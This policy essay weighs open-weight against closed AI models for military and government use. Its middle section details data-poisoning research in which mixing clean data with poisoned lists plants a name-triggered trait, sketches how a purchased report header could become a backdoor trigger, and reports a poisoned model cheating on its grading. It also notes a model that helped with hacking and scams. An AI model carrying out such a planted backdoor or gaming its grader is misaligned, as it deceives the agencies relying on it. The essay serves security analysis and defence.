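Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in an interview that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source." TechSpot quoted the interview in its coverage of the Pentagon's May agreements. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities." Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says members will use open technologies to fix and disclose vulnerabilities.

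There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws in open models, since Tan and colleagues needed to download public models to do their work. But an agency benefits from such work only if it uses the results.

According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, the Alliance's founding case study is a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face in which an open-weight model succeeded where closed tools failed. The example concerns control over the model. Defenders who control a model can remove refusals that interfere with their work, as Scale AI did for military planners. But one incident chosen by advocates doesn't show how often this control matters or what an attacker could do with the same weights.

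The remaining argument for open weights is that no supplier can withdraw the model. The Pentagon wants several suppliers to guard against a withdrawal, and allied governments have even more reason to guard against one, because Washington can cut them off as well. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department's temporary restrictions on Fable 5 were the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. A foreign ministry that depended on Fable 5 could have lost access, while one running Llama on its own servers would have kept it.

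Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, whoever develops them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Georgetown's CSET observes that the effects of open models are often hard to quantify, so people tend to rely on whichever benefits or risks they already care about most.

### How far does the comparison with software hold?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies' July letter, compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military uses. The comparison works well for control, because an agency can keep, change and run its copy of Llama much as it can its copy of Linux.

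The comparison with open-source software works less well for review. Brookings expects an open-source model to come with its training data and code, and publishing the weights without them is closer to giving away a finished program without its source code. Withers (2024) told the Commerce Department in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that open-weight models offer some of the benefits of open-source software, with important distinctions.

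Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, because a jailbreak for Llama doesn't point to a faulty line of code that someone can correct. Outside review therefore helps a deployer only if it leads to enough repairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary could find 10 usable flaws in a model while its weights were secret and 30 once they were public. Publication would make the deployer safer only if outsiders found more than 20 of those 30 and the deployer fixed them before the adversary used them. No one appears to have published measurements of these numbers for any language model. Many people would expect outside review to make widely used software safer, but that seems less likely for a model on an isolated network, where repairs are uncertain and arrive late.

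A repair also leaves the adversary's copy unchanged, but the deployer can replace its own copy with a corrected one. An attack the adversary has saved is then useful only if it also works on the corrected version. If the developer publishes that version, the adversary can download it and test the attack. If an agency instead makes the correction privately, through its own fine-tuning, the adversary can't test the attack this way, but the agency has to pay for the work itself.

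### What inspection can miss

A backdoor is harder to find than an ordinary flaw. An agency with the weights can run as many tests as it likes, but it may miss the backdoor if none of them includes the trigger. Recent research shows that checking the training data can also fail.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

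The extra training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4 percent German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data settles an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It is easier for training to link German to the task, which is the larger part of each example, and the link then has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that the student picks up as

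L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises it to 76 percent, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3. The researchers chose the constants themselves, so the close match with the experiment proves little, but the formula shows why diluting the poison can strengthen it.

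This could happen to a careful contractor. Suppose he buys 5,000 translated reports, fine-tunes a test model on them and sees nothing wrong. He then mixes them with the agency's own reports in the same format, which gives the model a contrast between the two sets. If every purchased report had the same unusual header, that header might become the trigger, and an adversary could later put it in a document he expected the agency to collect. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but they have not tested this.

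Holding the same weights would help an adversary prepare such data. The number lists pass on a trait only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights. If an adversary knew that an agency was fine-tuning Llama 3, he could write the lists with his own copy, which he could not do if the agency used a closed model. Other methods don't require matching weights. Clarke and colleagues got a similar effect with old-fashioned bird names copied from a book, and the attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* worked across different models.

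A harmful trait may be harder to notice than an answer in German. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on its grading under a system prompt that asked it to. With clean examples mixed in, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 15.7 percent of the time under that prompt, compared with 6.7 percent without them. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5 percent, about the same as for the model before fine-tuning. A prompt that only resembled the trigger produced a rate of 9.5 percent, so a tester who roughly guessed the trigger might get a warning.

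These experiments used two small language models, a simple image classifier and purpose-built data. They don't show that the effect occurs in large models or in a model's original training. Studies also differ on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, constant number of examples could plant a backdoor in a guard model, however large its training set was. In *Phantom Transfer*, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. A deployer therefore has no reliable threshold below which suspect data is harmless.

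Closed models can have backdoors too, and their customers have fewer ways to look for them. These customers must also rely on the developer to remove a backdoor, whereas an agency that suspects its own fine-tuning data introduced one can start again from the public weights.

### The case for exclusive access

Some defense analysts worry less about attacks on a model than about losing the advantage it provides. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that American military superiority now depends on having better AI models than anyone else. Intelligence tools such as Maven and the systems that link sensors to weapons rely on the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop rivals from imitating these models through distillation, which requires only the models' outputs. Elbaum cites Stanford University's *AI Index*,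 which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one leaderboard at 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023.

He recommends that the Pentagon place liaisons inside the leading AI companies. When the liaisons learned of a breakthrough, the department would arrange a period of exclusive access before the model's public release. It would use that time to adapt the model with fresh data from military theaters, under automated safety checks.

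The argument for early access is sound but incomplete. Nobody can distill a model whose outputs they can't obtain, but how much the Pentagon would gain depends on how quickly it could put the model to use. If it received a model three months before the public release and rivals needed three months after the release to imitate it, the lead would be six months. But if testing, adapting and approving the model for a classified network took five months, American forces could use it for only one month before rivals caught up. Elbaum acknowledges that the military must integrate and test its models as well as get access to them.

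Delaying a model's release could also let a foreign competitor release a comparable one first. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. If the Pentagon had held Fable 5.1 back for 90 days, the Chinese model might have reached the public first, unless Moonshot needed Fable's answers to train Kimi.

Distillation is also only one reason for China's progress. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) lists it alongside smuggled American-designed chips and access to data centers abroad. The companies behind the July letter object to treating distillation as theft. CEPA reports that they want policymakers to distinguish a common training technique from unlawful misappropriation and address the latter through targeted laws. Their legal point is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Elbaum, since a lawful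 copy reduces a military lead as much as an unlawful one.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes limiting releases through tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. This would mainly keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A model judged harmless in public hands could still be vulnerable to attack once an agency deployed it, so the assessors would have to consider that risk separately.

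### How long does secrecy last?

A closed model's weights are secret only until someone steals them. Spies might break into the developer's network, recruit an employee or capture a machine that holds a copy. If, for illustration, the chance of theft were 10 percent a year, the weights would have a 73 percent chance of still being secret after three years and a less than 50 percent chance after seven. The developer and the Pentagon might not notice the theft.

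An adversary can also practice attacks on a closed model without stealing it. If the Pentagon uses a version of a model that the developer sells to the public, the adversary can test attacks on the commercial service through an intermediary, or develop them on surrogate models. Both methods give it less access to the target model than it would have if the Pentagon used Llama, which it could download. Only a model that the developer has not yet released, as in Elbaum's proposal, is completely out of reach.

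An agency that uses Llama knows from the start that its adversaries have the weights, and it can design its permissions, filters and tests accordingly. This knowledge helps only if the agency acts on it, and an agency with a closed model could take the same precautions. But the agency with the closed model may be less inclined to, because the precautions cost money and seem unnecessary while the weights are secret. If the weights then leaked, its system could be easier to attack than one built on Llama.

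If two agencies took the same precautions, the one with secret weights would be safer against documents planted by an adversary. This advantage matters more in mission planning than in aircraft maintenance.

### What do open weights cost in capability?

An agency that insists on American open weights must accept a weaker model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which put it 93 days behind the closed models and about three months ahead of Ergo.

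The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models from any country had been four months behind on average since January 2026. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a test they have seen, so private tests may be a better guide to unfamiliar work, including most military work. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

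Six months matters a lot for some jobs. An agency that searches software for weaknesses wants the best model available, because its opponents may have one nearly as good. Last year's model may be good enough to summarize a maintenance manual.

Many agencies would not get the newest closed model promptly anyway. In February 2026, Scale AI was still offering Llama 3, which was then nearly two years old. An agency that takes that long to replace a model loses more capability to its own procedures than to its choice of open weights.

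Elbaum's concern about helping rivals applies only weakly to American open-weight models at their current capability, because Chinese laboratories have a stronger model of their own and would learn little from copying Ergo.

### Models that an adversary trained

An adversary who downloads Llama has to search for its weaknesses, but one who trained the model a government uses could have planted weaknesses in it. That adversary would have chosen the training data, the trigger and the behavior it sets off, and could have made sure that ordinary tests missed the weaknesses. An air gap would not stop such a model from giving a false answer when the trigger appeared.

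The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to Just Security, the reports found significant security vulnerabilities, weak safeguards and close agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including webcam hijacking and romance fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

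None of these findings is evidence of a deliberate backdoor. On a classified network, where military users may want fewer refusals, the political slant could do more harm than the weak safeguards. A model trained on Beijing's account of a dispute over Taiwan might repeat it in a summary even if no one had planted a document in its sources. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) warns that the party's information control is embedded in Chinese models and can spread wherever people adopt them. An agency can test for slant by asking the model about subjects the agency knows well, which is far easier than guessing a backdoor's secret trigger.

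An agency also has to find out who trained its model at every stage. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro has published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A buyer who looked only at the publisher's name would think it was Brazilian. A buyer who checked only who made the original weights would classify DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3 as American. A government that considers China an adversary has reason to reject both models for sensitive systems, however well they do in tests.

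### What if China stops publishing?

Beijing may make the decision for some users by restricting access to Chinese models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through hosted services.

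In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri writes that the draft signals a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights and discusses what this would mean for other countries' control over their own AI. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

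A ministry that had built its systems on Kimi would keep its copies but might not get the next version. To stay current, it would have to move to another family of models and repeat its fine-tuning and testing, or use Moonshot's hosted service and let a Chinese company see its questions.
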